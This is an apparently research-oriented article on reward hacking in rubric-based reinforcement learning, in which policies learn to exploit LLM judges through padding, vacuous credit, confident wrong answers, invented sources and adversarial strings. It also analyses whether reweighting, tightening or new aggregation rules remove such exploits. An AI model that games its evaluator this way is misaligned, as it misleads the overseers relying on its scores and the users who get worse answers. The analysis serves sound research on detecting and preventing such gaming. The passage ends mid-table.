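# Whether changing the weights or criteria of a rubric removes exploits of LLM-graded rewards

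## How a rubric becomes a reward, and where exploits enter

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice, scientific explanation or creative writing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the scoring by checking the final number or running tests on the code. For open questions, developers have a second language model score the answers using a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that decides whether a response meets each criterion is called the judge. The resulting score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality of the answer, which nobody can measure directly at the scale of training.

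A policy trained long enough on a proxy may learn exploits, which are ways of responding that raise the score without improving the answer. This is called reward hacking. Developers who notice an exploit usually edit the rubric, but it is an open question how often the edit removes the exploit and how often the policy just learns another one.

### From criteria to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the formula that most later work uses. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the judge gives each criterion *j* a verdict *c<sub>j</sub>*, which is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. With *w<sub>j</sub>* as the weight of the criterion, the reward is a normalized weighted sum:

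$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when the weights are positive, and makes rewards comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. With a single criterion and an exact-match check in place of the judge, the formula becomes the ordinary reward for mathematics.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria specific to each prompt, based on a reference answer, and sort them into four categories. The weights in training were 1.0 (essential), 0.7 (important), 0.3 (optional) and 0.9 (pitfall). They phrased pitfalls positively, so a response earns points by avoiding them.

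One of their medical prompts describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is also risky. The table applies the rubric to two hypothetical answers. Answer A correctly calculates 780 mEq, cites the patient's values, notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution, and then recommends giving the whole amount at once. Answer B is one sentence recommending 150 mEq over four hours.

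| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | not met | not met |
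| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids giving the full dose with no warning about overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | 5.3 in total | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36 |

Answer B gives little detail, but its dose matches the reference answer. Answer A scores slightly higher even though its dose is wrong by a factor of five.

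Some rubrics also give negative weights to things a response should not do, and these penalties are terms in the same sum as the other criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward in which a response earns the absolute value of the weight when the undesirable feature is absent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts that amount when the feature is present, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

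Gunjal and colleagues call the scheme of separate verdicts and a fixed sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list with its category labels and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to 0 to 1. Implicit aggregation gave stronger results overall in their medical and science experiments. They describe fixed sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. With implicit aggregation, however, no one can tell how much each criterion counted. A sensible judge would probably mark Answer A down heavily for its dose, but the set-up doesn't require it.

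The reward then goes into a training algorithm, in most of this work GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each prompt the policy writes several responses, typically 8 or 16, and the algorithm compares each one with the group. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write it, response *i* with reward *R<sub>i</sub>* receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

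where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Only differences within the group matter. If all sixteen responses earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The same goes for a single criterion: one that every response meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out, however large its weight. An exploit, on the other hand, has to turn up by chance in only one response. If it lifts that response above the group average, training makes it more common.

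### Where an exploit can sit

Suppose the judge passes Answer A on the fourth criterion because all the steps to 780 mEq are there, but overlooks that no reduced dose follows. This judge error raises the reward from 0.38 to 0.51, although the answer is no better. A criterion is an overclaim when the training judge rules in the response's favor and a stronger judge, used only for checking, rejects that verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges making such errors repeatedly credited compound criteria on partial evidence. Judges also treated implied content as stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for an extreme case, in which the judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice although all the required content is missing.

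A judge can also be right about every criterion and still reward a bad response, because the rubric omits something that matters. Answer A could add three invented drug interactions and lose no points. The missing criteria tend to be the ones that would catch such errors. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that a response meets by containing something. Criteria that require the judge to verify truth, or that forbid something, held 8.6%. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%, so human-written rubrics lean the same way, though less strongly. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the fact that a rubric writer can list what an answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it might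 be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

The last place an exploit can enter is the aggregation rule. Answer A earns its 0.38 even though the judge makes no mistakes and the rubric plainly asks for the right dose. Missing the dose loses a fixed number of points, and points from other criteria make up for it. Any weighted sum permits this kind of compensation. A training rubric reproduced in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how easy the substitute points can be to earn. The prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs earns 10 points, while repeating the user's statement that the pain came after a car accident earns 8.

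These sources of error overlap in practice. A long, padded answer may score higher because the judge is lenient, because no criterion penalizes padding, and because the sum adds points for each extra item. Researchers disagree about how much each source contributes. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute much of the damage that remains under a strong judge to what rubrics leave out, though they say their evidence is correlational and does not establish a cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a large part of the same damage comes from the weighted sum. Resolving the disagreement requires experiments that change one component at a time.

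### Four repairs

Reweighting changes the weights and leaves the wording and number of criteria alone. In the bicarbonate example, tripling the weight on the 150 mEq criterion works well enough, giving Answer B 0.53 and Answer A 0.27. In one of its medical experiments, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria that asked for needless tests a weight of −1. Yang and colleagues drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, which amounts to setting those weights to zero for that step. No choice of weights can correct a false verdict or score something that no criterion mentions.

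Tightening a criterion means rewording it so that fewer responses meet it. For example, the fourth criterion in the table could require the answer to state the figure of 150 mEq, which would give the judge less discretion to pass Answer A. But a tightened criterion often becomes a compound one, with several conditions in a single sentence, and judges tend to pass compound criteria on partial evidence.

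Developers can add criteria to cover what a rubric omits. They might add one that forbids recommending the full calculated dose at once, or they might add a general criterion to every rubric. One variant in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does the latter, with a criterion for whether the response answers what the user asked, stays in scope and suits the person asking. If the rubric score is a weighted sum, though, a response that fails the new criterion can still make up the points on other criteria.

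A developer can change the aggregation rule without changing the criteria. One option is to group criteria so that a response gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in it. Another is a minimum rule, which scores a response by its worst criterion. A gate sets the reward to zero when some condition fails, so a gate on the dose would give Answer A zero. These strict rules weaken the training signal because more responses end up with the same score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical rubric into a single pass-or-fail item, and about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses then contained only identical rewards, so GRPO could learn nothing from them.

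### What counts as removing an exploit

A repair succeeds by a narrow standard if the policy stops the particular behavior, such as recommending 780 mEq or restating the question to collect points. It succeeds by a broad standard if quality recovers on a measure that was not part of the training reward.

Removing an exploited behavior doesn't always improve the answers. If a developer penalizes answers that give the full dose, the retrained policy may name no dose at all, which removes the behavior without helping the patient. Answer quality should also be compared with the model's quality before training, since a repaired policy may beat the exploited one and still answer worse than the original model. A policy that training has barely changed will show neither the exploit nor the loss of quality, so an apparent recovery means little unless the policy has also learned something.

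Researchers have used three kinds of outside measure for the broad standard, and each has a weakness that affects how far its results can be trusted.

A reference judge is a stronger model, or a panel of models, that grades the policy's responses on the same rubric but never supplies the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they explicitly say is not ground truth. They compared each member with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that averages over passes and fails, with 100 being perfect. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in their training runs, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the panel members agreed with the experts modestly more than it did. On a different set of responses, each panel member agreed with the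 majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with all three models sharing some errors.

Yang and colleagues suggest getting around part of this problem by checking whether the training judge's and reference judge's scores diverge during training, ignoring the size of the gap between them. A reference judge that is always too strict lowers all its scores by a constant, which cannot make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. They concede that this argument fails if the reference judge's errors change with the policy's style. The main weakness of a reference judge, however, is that it uses the same rubric, so it also misses anything the rubric omits.

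Held-out criteria, which come from another source and which the policy never trained on, avoid that problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a set of HealthBench criteria on which physicians had reached consensus. For a user who writes only "My baby has a fever", one such criterion requires that a referral to emergency care not get lost in wordy text, which an ordinary list of facts to mention would not cover. But a language model still has to apply the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model used for this, had an agreement score of 0.62 with physicians' labels, compared with an average of 0.65 for the physicians themselves. On complex responses, which arguably matter most here, the model scored 0.45 and the physicians 0.57.

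A rubric-free judge compares two responses, usually one from before training and one from after, without seeing the rubric. It can detect faults that no rubric writer anticipated, but it also has its own biases. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists the known biases of LLM judges, including biases toward longer answers, their own answers and whichever answer comes first. Researchers can cancel the order bias by showing each pair in both orders. The judge's instructions add further preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, instruct the judge to score completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety separately, and to rank a short accurate answer above a long list with several errors. So "rubric-free" means free of the training rubric, and the outcome can depend on how a given model trades completeness against length. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher,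 Answering Worse*, two rubric-free judges compared the untrained model with the trained policy under the same instructions. Among the pairs on which each judge reached a stable decision, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1.2%.

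## The argument that optimization moves to the next weakest criterion

One general argument is that none of these repairs will work for long. Every rubric has a gap, because it omits something that matters or the judge gets one of its criteria wrong. Training reinforces the easiest ways to gain points, and exploiting a gap is often easier than giving a better answer. Editing the rubric changes which points are easiest to gain but leaves other gaps, so the policy stops using one exploit and learns another.

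Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, write that when developers discover an exploit and patch the reward, new gaming tends to follow on dimensions that nobody was monitoring. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug".

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point about judges in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a training run on math problems in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The policy's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge gave full marks. Developers can add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge has its own adversarial examples, and Karpathy thinks the supply is infinite. He added that a few rounds of patching would probably make them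 harder to find, though he wasn't sure. This is a large concession, because an exploit does no harm if training can't find it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, describes a variant of this argument in which an AI system with a new restriction tends to pick the strategy closest to the banned one. If a developer penalizes recommending 780 mEq of bicarbonate at once, this variant predicts a recommendation of 700, while the general argument also allows a move to something unrelated, such as restating the question. One commenter objected that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to see when to fix the model itself, and to write patches that generalize somewhat.

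Others treat exploits as ordinary defects in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes existing work for either diagnosing reward hacking or fighting it during training, without fixing the rubric's faults. Its method repairs the rubric before training. If optimization does move to the next weakest criterion, this repair should only delay reward hacking.

### Every rubric has a gap

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) bases this claim on the economics of contracts. Some contracts have gaps because they were badly drafted, and others because certain terms would cost too much to enforce. Rewards have a similar problem because a developer may know what a good answer is but have no workable way to score it during training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also assumes that proxy rewards for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified in practice.

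There is direct evidence from rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical prompts with a strong judge, then had a reference panel of judges compare it with the untrained model. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

So the claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much damage a gap can do. The strongest-looking theoretical result on that question comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

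$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In words, there is at least one pair of policies that the proxy puts in the wrong order.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy gives points for the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the omission is harmless, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less. If the proxy covers only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Wrong weights can also be either harmless or hackable. Equal weights are harmless when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because cleaning the two lesser rooms then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less. A rubric with yes-or-no criteria and a perfect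 judge closely resembles this example, so some omissions and some wrong weights in a rubric do no harm.

That changes once the robot can randomize. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, half the time, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The harmless proxy that omits the kitchen gives them 0.5 and 0, while their true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals occur very generally. If the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because those policies also contain an open set.

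The result is milder for finite sets of policies. There is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the earlier condition to this one. But the fact that such a proxy exists is no reason to think that a developer's rubric is one.

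The theorem about open sets does not prove that reward hacking is inevitable, because it concerns whether a misordered pair of policies exists, not whether training ever moves from the better policy to the worse one. A robot that maximizes the proxy that leaves out the kitchen always cleans two rooms out of three, even though the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite an experimental study by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem also covers only finite environments in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. A rubric score meets that condition if the whole response counts as one action, but a neural network cannot represent every distribution over responses, so it is unclear whether the open-set condition holds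 for language models.

The theorem is also little help in choosing between repairs. Under its conditions, a rubric is hackable and almost certainly remains so after an edit, whether the developer changes the weights, adds twenty criteria or switches to a minimum rule. Only an edit that makes the reward rank policies exactly as quality does would make the rubric unhackable.

### Training collects the cheapest points

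Economists worked out this part of the argument for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The article also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

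In their model an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured task. *C*<sub>11</sub>, *C*<sub>12</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> are second derivatives of the agent's cost of effort, *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> is the noise in the measurement. *C*<sub>12</sub> is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and pay for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If *B*<sub>2</sub> is twice *B*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub> is one half, the numerator is zero, and so is the best rate of pay. But if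 *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative, so that work on one task makes the other easier, paying for the measured task improves both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove the stronger result that a fixed wage with no incentives can be best. The proof assumes that effort on the two tasks is perfectly interchangeable, the unmeasured task is essential, and the agent does some work without incentives. Under these conditions, any reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured task to zero.

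Whether a given rubric meets such conditions is an empirical question. Working through the bicarbonate formula probably helps a model reach a sensible dose, so rewarding the calculation could improve the recommendation even if no criterion covers the recommendation itself. But listing fifteen warning signs makes it harder for the patient to find the one that matters. In the economic model, an employer who can't measure a task can still encourage it by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. A developer who removes the weight from formatting criteria is doing much the same thing.

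Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an AI system that optimizes a proxy for a long time. A person cares about *L* attributes, which trade off against each other because resources are limited, but can include only some of them in the proxy. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score higher.

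An attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. To guarantee that utility falls below any chosen level, the paper adds two conditions. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, the minimum of some unnamed attribute must be low enough. The compactness condition is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee to hold for every proxy of this kind.

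The harm from optimizing an incomplete proxy depends heavily on how low the omitted attributes can fall. In one of their examples, a recommendation system has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, full optimization gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a utility of 14.1. This is well below 20, but the loss is limited, and a system that began with 10 units of revenue and nothing else would have improved. For a rubric, the harm depends on how bad an answer can get in the respects that no criterion covers. A little too much background in a medical answer does limited harm, but recommending a lethal drug combination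 does far more.

In both models the agent knows what it will earn for each kind of effort, but a language model in training doesn't have this information. With GRPO, it learns an exploit easily if the exploit appears often among the sampled responses and scores well above the group average. A run of 600 steps with 100 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt produces 960,000 responses. An exploit with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per response would appear about ten times. One with a chance of 1 in 100 million would probably never appear, however many points it was worth. These odds change during training, because a policy that already pads its answers is more likely to produce new forms of padding. This makes the LessWrong version of the argument somewhat plausible, since close variants of a banned exploit are the most likely to be sampled next.

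Repeated criteria also make an exploit easier to learn. Yang and colleagues point out that many rubrics reuse generic criteria such as "well-organized" across prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion everywhere by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, so success on one prompt reinforces the habit on the others.

Genuine improvement also raises the score, and early in training it may be easier to find than exploits. Karpathy guessed that training against a language-model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without any repair, the reference judge's score on a separate benchmark rose until about step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing. The policy seems to have learned exploits mainly after it ran out of easier genuine improvements.

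### A worked example with four criteria

The most important claim for developers is that fixing a rubric only changes which points are easiest to earn. An invented example shows when this is true. A user asks whether to repair or replace an old boiler. The judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 on each of the rubric's four criteria: whether it states a decision, whether it is accurate, how much it covers, and its tone.

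The honest answer, H, is the most useful of the three and scores a decent 0.6 on every criterion. The padded answer, E1, gives exhaustive and accurate information about boilers but barely makes a recommendation. E2 makes a firm but wrong recommendation based on false claims.

| | Decision | Accuracy | Coverage | Tone | Equal weights | Decision ×3 | Decision and accuracy ×3 | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
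| H (honest) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E1 (padded) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| E2 (confident, wrong) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the padded answer, E1, scores highest. A developer who notices this might triple the weight on stating a decision. That puts E1 below H, as intended, but it raises E2 to 0.80, higher than any answer scored before the change. If the developer also triples the weight on accuracy, E1 scores highest again.

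No other choice of non-negative weights would work either. The average scores of E1 and E2 on the four criteria are 0.6, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.85, each at least as high as H's score on that criterion. With any such weights, the average reward of the two exploits is therefore at least 0.60, so at least one of them must score 0.60 or more. At best, H ties with both exploits, when all the weight is split evenly between decision and accuracy.

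The same reasoning gives a general test for reweighting. Let *h<sub>j</sub>* be the honest answer's score on criterion *j*, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* the score of exploit *i* on that criterion. Non-negative weights can put the honest answer strictly above a finite list of exploits exactly when there are no mixing proportions λ<sub>i</sub>, non-negative and adding up to 1, for which

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,e_{ij}\ \ge\ h_j\quad\text{for every criterion } j$$

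If such a mixture exists, the averaging argument shows that no weights can work. If no such mixture exists, suitable weights must exist by Ville's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities. The mixture is only a calculation, so it can exist even if nobody could write an answer that combines the two exploits.

With only one exploit, the test is easy to pass, because reweighting works whenever the exploit scores below the honest answer on at least one criterion. It is harder to pass when several exploits have different weaknesses, because in the mixture one exploit's high score on a criterion offsets another's low score. Reweighting can still work. If E2 scored 0.8 instead of 1.0 on stating a decision, weights of 0.55 on decision and 0.45 on accuracy would give H 0.60, E1 0.56 and E2 0.53. But those weights put no weight on coverage or tone, so a policy trained on them could neglect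 both without losing reward.

The result also depends on how good honest answers can get. If training could raise H to 0.8 on every criterion, H would outscore both exploits under equal weights, and the developer could have kept the original rubric.

The minimum rule ranks H first without any tuning, because E1 and E2 each have one very low score that their other scores can't offset. Strict rules like this lose some training signal, but in this example the rule removes both exploits at once, which no set of weights can do.

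### Exploits that fool the judge everywhere

Now suppose the policy discovers E3, which recommends the wrong thing and supports it with a safety standard that doesn't exist. The judge is impressed and gives it 0.9 on all four criteria. Changing the aggregation rule cannot help here. Let *f* be any rule that turns four scores into a reward and never lowers the reward when one of the scores goes up. Starting from H, raise the scores to 0.9 one at a time:

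$$f(0.6,0.6,0.6,0.6)\le f(0.9,0.6,0.6,0.6)\le f(0.9,0.9,0.6,0.6)\le f(0.9,0.9,0.9,0.6)\le f(0.9,0.9,0.9,0.9)$$

The first reward is H's and the last is E3's, so H can at best tie with E3. The proof covers weighted sums with non-negative weights, minimum rules, groups of criteria that must all hold, and gates that open once a score is high enough. It doesn't cover a rule that subtracts points for a high score on one of these criteria, but such a rule would also penalize honest improvement.

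H can rank above E3 only if the scores themselves change. A better judge might recognize that the standard is invented, or tighter wording in the criteria might make the judge less likely to reward it. A developer could also add a criterion, such as whether every standard the answer cites exists. H scores 1 on this criterion and E3 scores 0. Suppose E1 and E2 also score 1, since padding and confident error don't involve invented sources.

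| | New criterion | Equal weights | New criterion ×2 | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| E1 (padded) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| E2 (confident, wrong) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| E3 (invented standard) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, E3 still beats H by 0.72 to 0.68 after the new criterion is added, because of its other scores. Doubling the weight on the new criterion puts H ahead of E3. Training a policy on that version would discourage it from inventing standards, but padding would then score highest, as the general argument predicts. H ranks first only when the new criterion is combined with the minimum rule.

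Some rubric repairs merely move the exploit to another criterion. Whether a repair does this depends on which exploits exist and which criteria each one scores poorly on. In practice the developer doesn't have a full list of exploits, and the policy may later find one that scores well on all five criteria.

### Whether repeated repairs can keep up

Wang and Huang offer a proof that the problem is permanent, but it shows less than their conclusion suggests. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among *N* dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only *K*. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the true objective, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Only the true objective rewards effort on the uncovered dimensions, so the agent puts relatively too little effort there. They prove that total quality is therefore always below the best achievable with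 the same budget.

Extending an evaluation to more dimensions can steadily improve total quality even while it remains below the best possible. Suppose there are three equally important dimensions, quality on each is the square root of the effort put into it, λ is one half, and the evaluation rewards each dimension it covers at its true value. With total effort fixed at 1, total quality is 1.63 when the evaluation covers one dimension, 1.67 when it covers two, and 1.73, the best possible, only when it covers all three.

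Evaluation in this model can only distort effort. Without any evaluation reward, the agent would reach the full 1.73, because it already shares the true objective and always spends its whole budget. Developers train on rubrics because they expect the policy to improve, and the model cannot represent that improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that updating the proxy can keep a system aligned with what a person wants, but only under restrictive conditions. In their model, a person watches the system and can replace its proxy or switch it off at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in one it includes, before the person can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the system off at once and gain nothing.

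The outlook improves if the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unnamed attributes only when this frees resources for named ones. The person should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resource spent:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the level of attribute *i*, *U* is utility and *C* is the resource constraint. If the proxy values the named attributes correctly at the current state, any increase in the proxy near that state raises true utility. The person can keep gaining by repeating the procedure, provided the system changes little between updates. The guarantee ends when the attributes the person can name and the next one in line are all equally sensitive. The proof also assumes smooth functions with diminishing returns.

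Some developers now use a similar remedy for rubrics. *MetaRubric*, for instance, revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. The theory suggests that such a method works only if revisions come often enough that the policy hasn't moved far in between, and if whoever makes them knows which aspects of quality currently matter most, which a score on the old rubric won't show. The efficiency condition is more doubtful, because nothing in the training algorithm prevents poor trades. A policy that invents a drug interaction, for example, gives up accuracy and may gain very little from it.

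Repairs can also succeed if they are held to a weaker standard. Under the definition from *Correlated Proxies*, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some reference policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy, so a single misordered pair is no longer enough to make it hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards produced by its repair method are not hackable in this sense.

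The weaker definition is closer to what a developer wants to know because it compares the trained model with the one they started from. A policy can meet this definition and still pad its answers, as long as the answers are no worse overall than before. But the theorem applies to one particular method and gives no guarantee to a developer who edits a rubric by hand.

### What would refute the argument

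The claim that every rubric has a gap is nearly impossible to refute and not very informative, but experiments can test whether the gap matters. If a policy trains for a long time on a repaired rubric and its answers keep improving on an outside measure, the remaining gaps are too small or too hard to reach to do much damage. In that case the repair has done more than move the problem to another criterion, even if the policy has picked up a new exploit.

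If a policy had ample opportunity to use a known exploit and did not, that would be evidence against the claim that training finds the easiest points. Researchers have tested this by planting biases in a judge, and policies did not exploit some of them. These cases do not necessarily refute the claim, because a policy may ignore one exploit when another earns more reward.

The best evidence against the claim that a repair only changes which points are easiest to earn would be a repair that leaves honest work as the easiest way to earn them. The minimum rule does this for E1 and E2 in the boiler example. In a training run, the old exploit would disappear, overclaims would fall instead of shifting to other criteria, and the policy would still learn from the reward.

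Short runs can't show whether a repair worked or only postponed the decline. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, a developer who stopped at step 200 would have seen no sign of trouble. A fair test of a repair therefore has to continue well past the step at which the unrepaired policy started to get worse.

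## A better judge with the same rubric: medical and science training runs

Developers tighten a criterion when the judge keeps passing answers that don't meet it. Switching to a better judge addresses the same errors without changing the rubric, so it gives a rough upper limit on what tightening could achieve. In an experiment published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained the same model on the same rubrics with a weak judge and with a strong one. Some damage remained under the strong judge, and clearer wording would probably not have prevented it.

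### Four training runs

All four runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Two used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other, with identical training settings. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weaker judges.

To choose the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had seven candidate models grade answers from the untrained policy, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of their reference panel of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were criteria it wrongly marked as met.

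A judge that shows good agreement before training can still give bad verdicts later. In the mathematics runs of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned judge that had done well on a fixed test set began giving inflated rewards after about 450 training iterations. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore kept checking their judges as the policy changed.

Language models wrote the rubrics, which came from the dataset in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The models were told to write criteria that each assess one thing. A final stage then added stricter criteria. For example, if the earlier rubric only checked whether code was correct, this stage might add a check on how the code handles an edge case. So these rubrics had already gone through a kind of tightening before training.

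### How many of the new points were false

A policy's training score rises when its answers improve and also when it learns to fool the judge. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues took 300 test prompts in each field and recorded, every 25 training steps, which criteria the training judge had just begun to mark as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

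$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{W_{\text{rejected}}}{W_{\text{new}}}$$

Here *W*<sub>new</sub> is the total weight, over all test prompts, of the criteria that the training judge passes at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. *W*<sub>rejected</sub> is the part of that weight on criteria that the whole panel rejects. If the judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count toward *W*<sub>rejected</sub>.

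| Run | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly passed before training | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length | Change in rubric-free overall rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% | 4.1× | −2.26 |
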